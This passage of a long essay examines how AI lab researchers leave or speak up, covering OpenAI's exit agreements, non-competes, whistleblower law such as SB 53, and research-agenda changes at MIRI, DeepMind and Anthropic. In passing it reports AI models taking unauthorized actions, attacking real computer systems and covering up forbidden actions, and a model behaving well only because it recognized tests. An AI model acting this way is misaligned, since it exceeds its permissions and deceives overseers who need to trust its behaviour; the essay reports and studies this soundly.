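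The clearest change at the companies was in what executives said. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay on September 12 calling for AI development to be paced, and told CNN the next day that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". But he wrote in the essay that pacing did not mean halting the training of models, while Coxon had suggested that a temporary ban on improving them might be necessary. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said two days before the resignation that he favored both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules.

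Amodei's agreement that AI might be catastrophic also shows that warning a director has limited effect when he already knows the danger. He and Coxon disagreed about whether Anthropic should keep building AI. When Coxon resigned, Amodei lost one recent hire and learned nothing new about that question.

Some steps that might look like responses to Coxon's resignation came before it. Nolan reported that both companies had paused some training while they investigated their models' unauthorized actions, and linked the pauses partly to the July statement. OpenAI still began training a much more powerful model on August 28. By mid-September, nobody had announced that Coxon's resignation had stopped a training run, and Congress had not passed a law because of it.

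Coxon did get an audience that he probably would not have had as a new employee. New York City Council Speaker Julie Menin asked him to testify on October 5 alongside representatives of some of the largest AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). The council was then considering a package of bills on AI safeguards.

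## Contracts, equity and whistleblower law as prices on leaving and speaking

Jacob Coxon gave up his unvested Anthropic shares by resigning, and would have lost them even if he had published no posts. A researcher who left OpenAI in early 2024 and published similar posts could also have lost vested shares, which were already earned. Terms like these can put a price on criticizing the company that is separate from the price of leaving.

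Hirschman argued that an organization with heavy penalties for leaving protects itself against the threat to leave, one of its members' best weapons. If the penalties are severe, members may not dare even to mention leaving. He thought the effect on voice depended partly on what members had to give up to join. People are born into a family or a nation without giving up anything, and they often argue fiercely because they can't easily get out. Criminal gangs and totalitarian parties demand a lot from people who join and severely penalize those who leave, and they can suppress voice as well. They lose both ways of finding out what has gone wrong, and Hirschman suspected that this made them less durable than families and nations.

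AI labs are much milder. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees openly threatened to resign, but they were supporting the chief executive, whose company controlled their equity. OpenAI's exit terms were a problem mainly for people who wanted to criticize him.

### What OpenAI's departing staff had to sign

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper published OpenAI exit documents in Vox. The documents required departing employees to sign a general release within 60 days or lose their vested equity, which for some was worth millions of dollars. Signers promised never to criticize the company. In her first report, which Willison quotes, Piper wrote that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it.

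In two cases Piper reviewed, the paperwork expired after a week, well before the 60 days were up. One employee asked for two more weeks to study it, and a company representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity". Most people signed. When one former employee refused and consulted a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat, telling him he could not join future tender offers, in which a private company occasionally lets staff sell their shares. He would have kept his equity but might never have been able to sell it.

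OpenAI's equity documents also let the company cancel the vested equity of anyone it dismissed. An employee dismissed for arguing too hard could therefore have lost past earnings along with the job.

Sam Altman apologized, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. His signature was on the equity documents, dated April 2023. The threat could keep people quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out. For a researcher with $2 million in vested equity who saw a 20% chance of losing it by criticizing the company, the expected cost of speaking was $400,000.

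Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left OpenAI in April 2024. He thought the equity he was giving up probably made up at least 85% of his family's net worth, though he found it hard to value. He gave it up to keep the option of speaking later, though he wrote that he didn't yet know what he would want to say and was a bit scared of media attention. OpenAI later restored his equity, according to Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who represented him.

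### A tax on criticism

Suppose a researcher has $2 million in vested equity and $1 million unvested. Under OpenAI's old terms, the choices looked like this:

| | Vested equity | Unvested equity | Freedom to criticize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays | Keeps $2 million | Continues to vest | At the risk of dismissal |
| Leaves and signs | Keeps $2 million | Loses $1 million | None |
| Leaves and refuses to sign | May lose $2 million | Loses $1 million | Yes, except for confidential information |

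Leaving meant losing $1 million whether or not the researcher signed the agreement. Refusing to sign put another $2 million at risk, and only someone who might want to criticize OpenAI had much reason to refuse. A contented researcher would lose nothing by signing. The agreement therefore penalized voice from without, meaning criticism after leaving, much more heavily than exit.

The agreement could still affect the decision to leave. A worried researcher who can't afford to speak after leaving has less reason to go. Their threat to resign is also weaker, because a director who expects them to sign has to worry only about replacing them. But many employees apparently learned about the agreement only when they left, so it could not have kept them in the job.

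The secrecy also misled outsiders, who couldn't tell a satisfied former employee from a silenced one. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimates that hundreds of former staff were bound by non-disparagement promises.

It is less clear how much criticism the money prevented. Beth Barnes, who signed the release and later founded the AI evaluation group METR, said that fear of financial penalties had never affected her decisions. It hadn't occurred to her that OpenAI could take back her equity. She thought confidentiality agreements did more to discourage criticism, along with the labs' informal power to stop collaborating with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends. Many researchers also wanted to be seen as neutral experts instead of campaigners, and none of these pressures depended on the exit agreement.

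### The changes of May and June 2024

OpenAI reversed its policy less than a week after Piper's first report. In a memo that CNBC obtained, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also said it would remove the promise not to criticize from its standard exit paperwork and release people who had already made it, unless the promise was mutual. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), this freed a majority of former employees.

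Some former staff received emails saying only that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the agreement, which is weaker than a release. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked there in 2017, noticed that his email allowed him to criticize the company but didn't clearly allow him to reveal that he had promised not to. He asked for permission and got it. Others may have kept quiet for the same reason, so the small number of public confirmations didn't show that few people had been freed from the agreement.

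OpenAI took longer to change its restrictions on selling shares. In at least two tender offers, former employees could sell no more than $2 million of equity, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. The lower limit made leaving more expensive for everyone, including people with no complaints. OpenAI gave both groups the same limit in June 2024.

Former staff have since criticized OpenAI in public. In April 2025 twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company, Fortune (2025) reported. They accused it of abandoning its nonprofit roots. Kokotajlo's refusal suggests that some might have spoken out under the old terms too, but it would have cost them much more.

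Anthropic's severance agreements had also routinely included promises not to criticize the company, as a co-founder confirmed after Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, raised the issue in mid-2024. The co-founder said Anthropic had never tied these promises to vested equity, was removing them, and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns.

### Shares that former staff can't sell yet

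People can have a financial reason to protect a former employer's reputation even if they have signed nothing. Roytburg (2026), in *‘I’m just stuck’*, interviewed Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months as a researcher. His shares, worth about $700,000, made up a huge proportion of his net worth, and he couldn't sell them until some time after the company went public. Within a day of announcing his departure, he wrote that the leading labs were overvalued and advised his former colleagues to sell while they could.

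If OpenAI's value fell by half, which Ho thought plausible, he would lose about $350,000. But one person's posts are unlikely to move the price much, so the shares gave him only a weak reason to keep quiet. Shares would give a stronger reason to a group of senior researchers whose joint warning could frighten investors.

Ho also disagreed with his colleagues about research. He thought models' poor judgment about which experiments to run was holding back AI progress, and he doubted that models would soon be able to improve themselves. He left to start a company that would sell training data for such tasks to the labs. His new business gives him a reason to promote this view, but he is also publicly criticizing his future customers.

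Employees who would lose unvested shares by resigning would usually lose them by being fired too, so the shares make it riskier to argue with a manager as well as more expensive to leave.

### Non-competes at Google DeepMind

A non-compete clause stops a former employee from working for a rival for a fixed period. *Business Insider* reported in April 2025 that some of Google DeepMind's researchers in Britain had clauses lasting six months, or a year for some senior staff. Google continued to pay at least some of them during that time, and said it used the clauses selectively. Nando de Freitas, who had moved from DeepMind to Microsoft, wrote that people were contacting him in despair about how to get out of their clauses.

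An AI researcher who has to spend a year on paid leave before joining a rival may lose the job offer, and their knowledge can go out of date in much less than a year. California courts refuse to enforce almost all non-competes, so a Google researcher in London could find it much harder to move to a rival than a colleague in California with the same skills.

In the small model of when researchers speak up, a researcher whose job was worth 4 spoke up when they had an offer worth 5, because threatening to take it gave them a 0.5 chance of changing the agenda. If a non-compete cuts the offer's value to 2.5, the threat is no longer credible and the chance falls to 0.2. With a 20% risk of dismissal and the model's other values unchanged, the expected gain is 1.2 and the expected cost is 1.3, so the researcher keeps quiet. This is the effect Hirschman described, and it can occur even if nothing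 restricts what the researcher may say.

Non-competes mostly affect researchers who want to try a different technical approach at another lab. Someone who wants to warn the public can usually join a charity or a government institute immediately. OpenAI's exit agreement had nearly the opposite effect, because it let people take their ideas to a competitor but not criticize the company.

### What the "Right to Warn" letter asked for

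On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws, which protect people who report illegal activity, were not enough because many of the dangers of AI were not yet illegal. They asked AI companies to do four things:

- Stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and stop retaliating against critics through their vested equity.
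- Give current and former staff an anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and a suitable independent organization.
- Let staff discuss risks openly, including with the public, as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, the only current lab employee to sign by name, said he had nothing to warn about at his current or former employers.

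The last request was the most controversial. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI thought it would let safety staff disclose secrets whenever they judged it right, and that product teams would respond by keeping safety staff out of meetings. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that colleagues had invited her into discussions about launches, knowing she might delay a launch, because they trusted her to be reasonable. Both may be right about their own companies. But if product teams at many companies reacted as Achiam predicted, safety staff would learn about fewer problems they could report, even though they were freer to speak.

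### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, took effect in January 2026 and gave the letter's signers part of what they wanted. It applies to companies that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations and places extra duties on those with over $500 million in annual revenue. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, from the AI law think tank LawAI, explains that protection depends on an employee's job.

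Any employee can report a violation of the law to the government or to a manager with authority to deal with it. This includes violations of SB 53 itself, such as a large developer making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or failing to follow its own published safety framework.

Only "covered employees" have explicit protection for reporting a catastrophic risk when nobody has broken the law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks this definition could include most people whose work relates to AI safety or only a few specialists, and that a court may have to decide which. Contractors and outside evaluators get no protection, although labs often rely on them to test for dangerous behavior.

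The risk must also involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model has to help create a weapon of mass destruction, carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escape human control. An employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the danger is specific and substantial, but doesn't have to be right.

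Under the wording that Counsel Stack reproduces, the law limits dismissals and also bars a developer from enforcing any contract that stops covered employees from making these reports. The reports must go to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with power over the employee or the problem, which excludes a warning posted on X, like Coxon's.

In California, an employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages and, if they win, recover lawyers' fees. The state's own fine is at most $10,000, about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. Ganz and Koch argue in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* that the protections are too weak as written but that the state could improve them by how it interprets the law. A critique in Tech Policy Press warns that the limits on these protections may discourage people with reasonable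 concerns from speaking up.

### The federal bill and the labs' own policies

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill that Republican Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with support from both parties, would go further. It would protect people who report violations of federal law, security lapses that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to deal with a substantial and specific danger to the public. The danger would not have to meet a threshold of 50 casualties. *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from Grassley's office, says the bill would also cover former employees. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and twice their lost pay.

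The Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it, and LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed no further action as of June 2026. Unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027, its supporters will have to introduce it again.

Companies can also make promises of their own. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns. Of the AI companies that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded in July 2025, only OpenAI had published its full whistleblowing policy. In its Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and said it would not use non-disparagement terms to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly. Companies can drop such promises, as Anthropic did with a different commitment from the same policy in February 2026.

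### Why disputes about research usually get no protection

The table applies SB 53 to five complaints that an employee of a large developer might take to the attorney general.

| Complaint | Covered employee | Other employee |
|---|---|---|
| The lab didn't report an incident in which an escaped model injured someone | Protected | Protected |
| The published safety framework describes a test that the lab has secretly stopped running | Protected | Protected |
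| The next model could cause $2 billion in damage through a cyberattack that no human directed | Protected | Probably not, unless the lab has broken the law |
| The lab's main safety method won't work on smarter models | Only if this creates a specific danger of the kinds listed | Probably not |
| The theory team should run experiments instead | Not protected | Not protected |

The first two complaints are about facts that an investigator could check. The last is about which research is likely to succeed, and well-informed people can disagree about that for years. To protect the last kind of complaint, a court would have to decide whether a manager moved a researcher because of the disagreement or because the research wasn't working, which is often hard to tell. Any researcher whose project lost funding could claim retaliation. Employers also have a right to choose what their staff work on.

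A research dispute can become reportable if a company misleads people about it. Suppose a lab states in its published framework that a method reliably detects deceptive models, but the lab's experiments show that it doesn't. A researcher who reports this is alleging that the lab made a false statement, whatever they think of the method's long-term promise.

The "Right to Warn" letter would have protected more. William Saunders, one of the signers, defines a risk-related concern in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* as an argument that a system is causing harm now or could cause it in the future. This definition would presumably cover the fourth complaint in the table, but the fifth still seems to fall outside it.

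SB 53 would have given David Matolcsi even less protection for his objections to ARC's agenda. The law doesn't apply to ARC because ARC doesn't train frontier models. He was also alleging that its plans probably wouldn't work, which is neither illegal nor dangerous in itself.

### Does anyone have to answer?

A safe channel for complaints helps people who are afraid to speak, but it does much less for those who stay silent because they expect nothing to change. Anonymity would not have helped Kokotajlo, for example, when he told Altman that OpenAI should "pivot to safety". According to Kokotajlo, Altman claimed to agree but little happened.

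SB 53 goes some way toward requiring companies to answer complaints. Large developers must let covered employees report dangers anonymously, give the person who complained monthly updates, and tell the board about complaints and responses every quarter. This makes it harder for a manager to suppress a complaint, but the company can still investigate, conclude that nothing is wrong and carry on. LawAI also points out that employees need only good faith to use the channel, but need reasonable cause to have a claim under SB 53 if someone discovers their identity and retaliates.

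Going to the board doesn't always protect people either. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI, says the company gave him a warning for sending its directors a memo about poor security. He says that when OpenAI dismissed him in 2024, it told him the memo was why it was firing him rather than warning him again. The company's official reason was that he had leaked information.

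The US State Department has a stronger duty to reply. Since 1971 its staff have been able to object to policy through a Dissent Channel, and its policy planners normally have to give a substantive answer within 30 to 60 working days. Unlike SB 53, the channel accepts complaints that a lawful policy is mistaken. In January 2017 about 1,000 diplomats and officials used it to oppose President Trump's ban on travel from seven mostly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should "get with the program" or go. The administration continued to defend the ban, so a duty to answer evidently doesn't force leaders to reconsider.

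A research group could adopt a similar rule without waiting for a law. The director might have to reply in writing to a serious objection within a month and name a result that would change the plan. If that result later appeared, the researcher could point to the reply, and the director would find it harder to demand different evidence. Anonymity would help little in a group of ten, where everyone would recognize whose argument it was, so the researcher would still need to trust the director not to hold the objection against them.

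Little public evidence shows how often lab employees use these channels. Starting in 2027, SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish anonymized information each year about the reports it receives from covered employees. This information won't cover complaints that stay inside the companies.

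## What safety research organizations show when their agenda is in doubt

Several AI safety groups have publicly given up a research agenda, so we can compare Hirschman's ideas with what their staff did. We need to decide what each explanation predicts before looking at what staff did, because otherwise almost any outcome can look like confirmation.

| Explanation | What an outsider should see when the agenda falters |
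|---|---|
| Mobile staff use their options | People resign soon after the doubts begin, or the agenda changes after staff whom the director can't replace object to it |
| Captive staff argue | Specialists object repeatedly while they still work there |
| Captive staff keep quiet | Little sign of doubt appears until the leaders change course or the doubters leave |
| Captive staff come to believe | Specialists rate the agenda higher than equally informed people elsewhere do, and rate it lower once they have other offers |
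| The staff mix narrows | Generalists leave first, specialists replace them, and the agenda becomes harder to change |
| Leaders respond to evidence | Bad results come before the change, and people with no stake in the agenda draw similar conclusions |
| Funders decide | Money runs short, or arrives with new conditions, before the change |
| The group hired like-minded people | Staff support the agenda from their first day, and most criticism comes from outside |

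The last three explanations don't depend on anyone's job prospects. Some of the others predict the same behavior, since frightened doubters and sincere believers would both raise few objections. Several could also be true at once, for instance if bad results give well-placed staff grounds to press their director.

The most useful observations fit one explanation and conflict with another. If leaders drop an agenda while donors are still happy to pay for it, the donors probably didn't make that decision. If an agenda continues for years after its leaders have lost faith in it, the staff may be keeping it going.

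### MIRI gives up its main research program

In 2017 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) started looking for a way to build AI without gradient descent, the method of repeated small adjustments used to train almost all current models. Outsiders saw little of this work. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, MIRI decided in 2018 to keep much of its research private by default, in case publishing it helped someone build dangerous AI.

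In December 2019 MIRI reported steady progress but disappointing concrete results. A year later, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), its executive director, Nate Soares, wrote that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Soares said he didn't know whether the theory was wrong, the problem was too hard or MIRI had carried out the work badly.

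Some of the staff then left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. Others tried to rescue the program or moved on to new experiments, and MIRI did not name anyone in either group.

These departures don't look much like exit in Hirschman's sense, because people left after the leaders had already changed direction. Specialists also failed to keep the agenda in place, although captive staff should have the most influence over an agenda when funding is secure. MIRI's funding seemed secure, since it had received about $6.4 million that year, mostly from Open Philanthropy, and had enough support to skip its winter fundraiser. The leaders still gave up their favorite program, and nothing suggests that donors made them do it.

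The best explanation is that the leaders responded to poor results, but we have only their own account of this, because secrecy kept outsiders from judging the results. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope for the underlying theory. The colleagues who tried to rescue the program may have had good reasons, or they may have been reluctant to waste years of work.

MIRI later described the 2017 program as heavy on engineering, so some of those who left could probably find software jobs. Two people whose work appeared in the 2020 update, Evan Hubinger and Buck Shlegeris, now hold senior positions at Anthropic and Redwood Research. We can't infer why they moved, but people with MIRI experience could find other work in AI safety if they had the right skills.

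### MIRI turns to policy and closes its theory team

MIRI also had a smaller group called Agent Foundations, which used mathematics to study what an agent is and how it should reason. One of its researchers, Scott Garrabrant, had developed a way to describe an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings. MIRI kept supporting the group after 2020 but did not try to expand it.

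In January 2024 MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. Its leaders thought the field was very unlikely to solve the alignment problem in time. They had also become more hopeful about an international halt to AI development, because the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI's leaders had expected. Malo Bourgon became chief executive at about the time the strategy changed, according to MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024).

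The announcement included an objection from a staff member, Lisa Thiergart, in a signed footnote. She argued that in the medium to long term MIRI was better placed to do research than to run public campaigns. She wrote that MIRI should hire more empirical researchers and do technical work that could support regulation. She expected more from persuading decision-makers at the labs than from new laws in the next one to three years.

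By May, MIRI ranked technical governance research alongside policy and communication, and above technical alignment research, which was close to part of what Thiergart had asked for. Her objection may not have caused this ranking, since MIRI had already promised some research in support of policy in the January announcement.

In January, MIRI had said it would continue its alignment research. In its June newsletter, MIRI (2024) announced that its theorists, the Agent Foundations team, would be "parting ways with MIRI" at the end of the month and would continue as independent researchers. Abram Demski, a member of the team, wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" it. By then he had been out of a job for a little over a month and had not yet found funding.

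Demski's account makes this sound more like a layoff, though someone who read only the newsletter might count it as a group of theorists choosing to leave. If we don't know who ended the arrangement, we can easily mistake a dismissal for exit.

Demski also wrote that engaging with the decision process had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year. MIRI therefore closed the team even though at least one theorist had taken part in the discussions. Clark, Golder and Golder's game predicts this outcome for people who can't credibly threaten to leave. But the leaders may also have listened carefully and remained unconvinced.

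Soares and Yudkowsky originally sponsored the team. By 2024 both believed that people should find ways to make humans smarter before attempting technical alignment, so the team was very unlikely to change their minds by proving another theorem.

Lack of money doesn't seem to have forced the decision. At the end of 2024, MIRI had enough in reserve for about two years, though it was unsure about funding after that (MIRI, 2024).

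The theorists planned to continue their research without MIRI's salaries, which suggests that they hadn't supported the research just to keep their jobs. The evidence would be stronger if they had been turning down good offers, because people who have lost a job and have few alternatives may still have a reason to believe in the only work they are trained for.

In its January announcement, MIRI described its staff as sharing "a loose set of intuitions" about the dangers of advanced AI. When it polled most of its researchers in late 2023, their median forecast put human-level AI nine years away, though one researcher said 52. They disagreed more about the remedy, and some had more hope for technical research than others. Hiring like-minded people may explain why they all took the danger seriously, but not why some wanted to give up on research.

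Outsiders defended the old agenda too. One commenter on the announcement guessed that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to form an original approach to the alignment problem, and that many of them had similar assumptions. The commenter therefore considered their failure weak evidence that the problem was hopeless, and compared them to the physicists who spent decades looking for the ether because they shared a mistaken idea of space and time.

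### Google DeepMind loses faith in a favorite method

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out how a neural network produces its answers by studying the numbers inside it. In 2024, many of them were working on sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that translates the first one's internal activity into a short list of features, which researchers hoped would match concepts people could recognize.

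Specialists were already discussing the method's faults in public. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that when an autoencoder's version of part of a model's internal activity replaced the original, the model usually got about as bad at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Leo Gao of OpenAI basically agreed. Neel Nanda, who led the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, replied that researchers didn't know how to judge an autoencoder's quality, but guessed that the method could still be useful.

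Nanda's team then compared autoencoders with a simpler method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained detectors on about 4,000 prompts to recognize when a user wanted to do something harmful, and tested them on another 3,850 prompts of different kinds, some containing unfamiliar tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on labeled examples, was nearly perfect even on the new kinds of prompt. A detector that used about 20 autoencoder features handled familiar prompts well but was distinctly worse on the new ones. Retraining the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half the gap.

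The DeepMind team deprioritized sparse autoencoder research in 2025. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result alone would not have made them change course, but other groups had reported similar failures. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) was one such report, though it wasn't fully independent, since Nanda and another DeepMind researcher co-wrote it.

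Later evidence from elsewhere supported the decision. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built an artificial test with known features. Three of the four leading kinds of autoencoder found only 7–9% of those features, even though they reproduced most of the variation in the data.

The people who gave up on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had worked hard on them, and at least some researchers had wanted them to succeed. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, researchers who ran similar tests recalled that promising results had repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method to compare against. This was discouraging because "we really wanted SAEs to win!" Unlike the students in Barry Staw's investment experiment, these researchers published the bad results and moved on.

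In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced a larger change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They gave up the goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. Instead, they would choose problems that mattered for safety, use whatever method worked, and check their progress on tasks with measurable results. They thought they had made significant tactical errors in 2024 by improving autoencoders without checking their progress on such tasks. Nanda told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead.

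Most of the team seems to have stayed. Six of the eight people who signed the autoencoder post also signed the December one. One of the two new names, Bilal Chughtai, had been at the nonprofit Apollo Research in January, according to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The other, Josh Engels, was a co-author of the paper by Kantamneni and colleagues. The agenda could therefore change without its supporters leaving first, though we can't tell from author lists whether anyone left unhappy.

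Voice inside the team probably helped. Nanda and colleagues had discussed many of these points for years with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind colleague, and in their acknowledgements they credit him with being right well before they were. Shah may well have had good outside offers, but nothing in the post suggests he needed to threaten to leave. The director wanted the research to succeed and could learn from a colleague's argument, as Hirschman expected when a decline is accidental.

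Nanda and colleagues also admitted that the team still disagreed about how much time to spend on curiosity-driven research. They denied that they had changed direction to prove themselves useful to Google, and said they had a lot of autonomy. Outsiders can't check these claims, but some people with no connection to Google had come to similar conclusions. One commenter, a longtime skeptic of mechanistic interpretability, thought the outcome had been entirely foreseeable and blamed the field's "genius worship".

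Another commenter, Richard, objected that people rarely make important scientific discoveries by asking what will have the most impact within ten years. Newton, for example, could not have predicted how understanding mechanics would change the world. Nanda and colleagues partly agreed, and thought some researchers should continue open-ended work. But they expected too many to choose it, because researchers enjoy it.

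The team could change its agenda without much risk to anyone's career, because its members expected their skills to transfer to other safety problems and could start on these without changing employers. DeepMind's experience is therefore little evidence of how captive staff respond when an agenda fails.

### The ambitious agenda continues at other companies

Researchers who still wanted to understand neural networks completely could pursue that goal elsewhere. Days after the DeepMind announcement, Gao (2025) defended the goal in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, speaking for himself, not OpenAI. He compared partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which can leave the programmer confused about what is wrong. Full understanding would be more like using a proper debugger, and it might remain useful when AI systems no longer resemble today's.

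Gao pointed to progress since 2022, when researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behavior. His team could now explain behaviors of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though only in models they had trained to be easier to understand. He admitted that every existing technique scored zero on the strictest tests. One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, so full understanding was probably impossible.

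Nick Cammarata, formerly of OpenAI, made a more radical argument at Goodfire, an interpretability company. Autoencoders are supposed to untangle neurons that each seem to do several unrelated jobs. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that researchers, himself included, had misread the evidence for this tangling, and that people can understand most neurons directly. If so, DeepMind was right to give up on autoencoders but may have been too pessimistic about the larger goal.

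His views don't seem to have hurt his prospects. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed buying Goodfire or partnering with it, and that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

A supporter of the ambitious agenda at DeepMind could therefore have looked for work at OpenAI or Goodfire. This makes the small amount of public protest hard to interpret, because dissatisfied researchers may have moved quietly, or there may have been few of them.

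### Anthropic changes its priorities

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change more gradually. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026) that the team had historically aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Over the past year, he wrote, it had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward new ways of describing how models think.

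Lindsey gave several reasons. Newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only what a model writes are more likely to miss a problem. Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know what the models were "thinking" when they did so. Explaining a model's mechanisms completely had also proved difficult.

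Lindsey had already shown that the practical approach could work. A year earlier, Nanda and colleagues had described a project by Lindsey's five-person team as a model for their own pivot. Anthropic had found no misaligned behavior when it tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When Lindsey's team suppressed this recognition, misaligned behavior appeared in about 8% of cases. Colleagues may have found this result more persuasive than a general argument about priorities, though the public record doesn't show how the rest of the department came to agree.

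It is also hard to tell whether researchers changed their priorities because of the evidence or because of their employer's needs. A lab is its research team's only funder, and Anthropic needs to monitor its models and explain their misbehavior whether or not anyone reverse-engineers a whole network. But those needs are also good reasons for safety researchers to change their priorities, so the change can benefit the company without the company having pressured them.

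People connected to Anthropic still study the basic parts of neural networks. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), published ten days before the update, describes work from the company's fellowship program. Shone and Dunlap found that individual neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Like Cammarata, they argued that neurons are easier to interpret than most researchers had assumed.

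The update is only a few days old, so we don't yet know whether anyone will leave because of it.

### Theorists and empirical researchers

MIRI's theorists had far fewer places to go than the interpretability researchers. In its 2024 announcement, MIRI called its research niches "far more unusual and constrained" than those at Redwood Research, where it often sent applicants who didn't fit. By contrast, Wiblin reported that mechanistic interpretability had grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* had authors from more than a dozen labs, nonprofits and universities.

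When their agendas lost support, the theorists lost their jobs, while most of the DeepMind researchers apparently kept theirs and changed projects. This fits the idea that staff with good outside options do better in a dispute. But the DeepMind researchers ran and interpreted the experiments and decided together what to do next, so they were not really bargaining with a director who wanted something else.

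Two other differences between the fields could explain the outcomes just as well. First, an interpretability team can find out within weeks whether its detector beats a simpler one, while a theorist may work for years without a result that would let a skeptic judge whether the approach is sound. Disagreements about theory therefore last longer, and leaders have to rely more on judgment. Second, the skills that attract outside offers also make it easier to change projects. An engineer who can train a linear probe instead of an autoencoder has less reason to fight for the autoencoder, even if no other company is hiring.

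We could separate these explanations by finding theorists with many job offers, or empirical researchers whose skills suit only one employer. For example, a mathematician that several universities want to hire has good outside options but still has to wait years for evidence about the agenda. None of these cases provides a clear example.

ARC is a better comparison for MIRI, because it also employed mathematicians who could do similar work in few other places. Matolcsi's long dispute with ARC's leaders fits the prediction that staff who can't easily leave will argue. ARC adjusted its plans but kept its central bets, which Paul Christiano still thought were worth making. MIRI's leaders had lost hope in technical research, and MIRI closed its theory team. The two groups of theorists probably had similar job prospects, so their leaders' beliefs seem to explain the different outcomes better than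 job prospects do.

The record doesn't support the drift argument, that the staff who find it hardest to leave gradually take over an agenda. MIRI in particular has changed direction repeatedly. Its founders set it up in 2000 to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, but around 2003 it began working on making such AI safe. It then spent years building a community of people concerned about the risks, before turning to mathematical theory in 2013, engineering in 2017 and policy in 2023.

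MIRI changed its staff to fit its agenda in 2024, when it closed the theory team and built up teams for communication and governance. If its leaders ever want to return to theory, the people they hired for policy work may object. That would be a better test of the drift argument than anything that has happened so far.

### What the public record leaves out

This comparison includes MIRI and the two interpretability teams because they announced a change. A group whose staff had kept a failing agenda in place would probably just keep publishing as usual. Looking at public pivots therefore makes organizations seem more flexible than they are, and the drift argument weaker than it may be. A fairer test would require choosing research groups when they were founded and following all of them, including any that never admitted a problem.

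"Most people pivot quietly," the skeptical commenter wrote when thanking Nanda, and even the groups that announce a change describe it mainly from the leaders' point of view. A joint post has to represent everyone who signs it, so a long argument can be reduced to one sentence about internal disagreement. We don't know who objected within the DeepMind team, how strongly, or whether anyone had another offer at the time.

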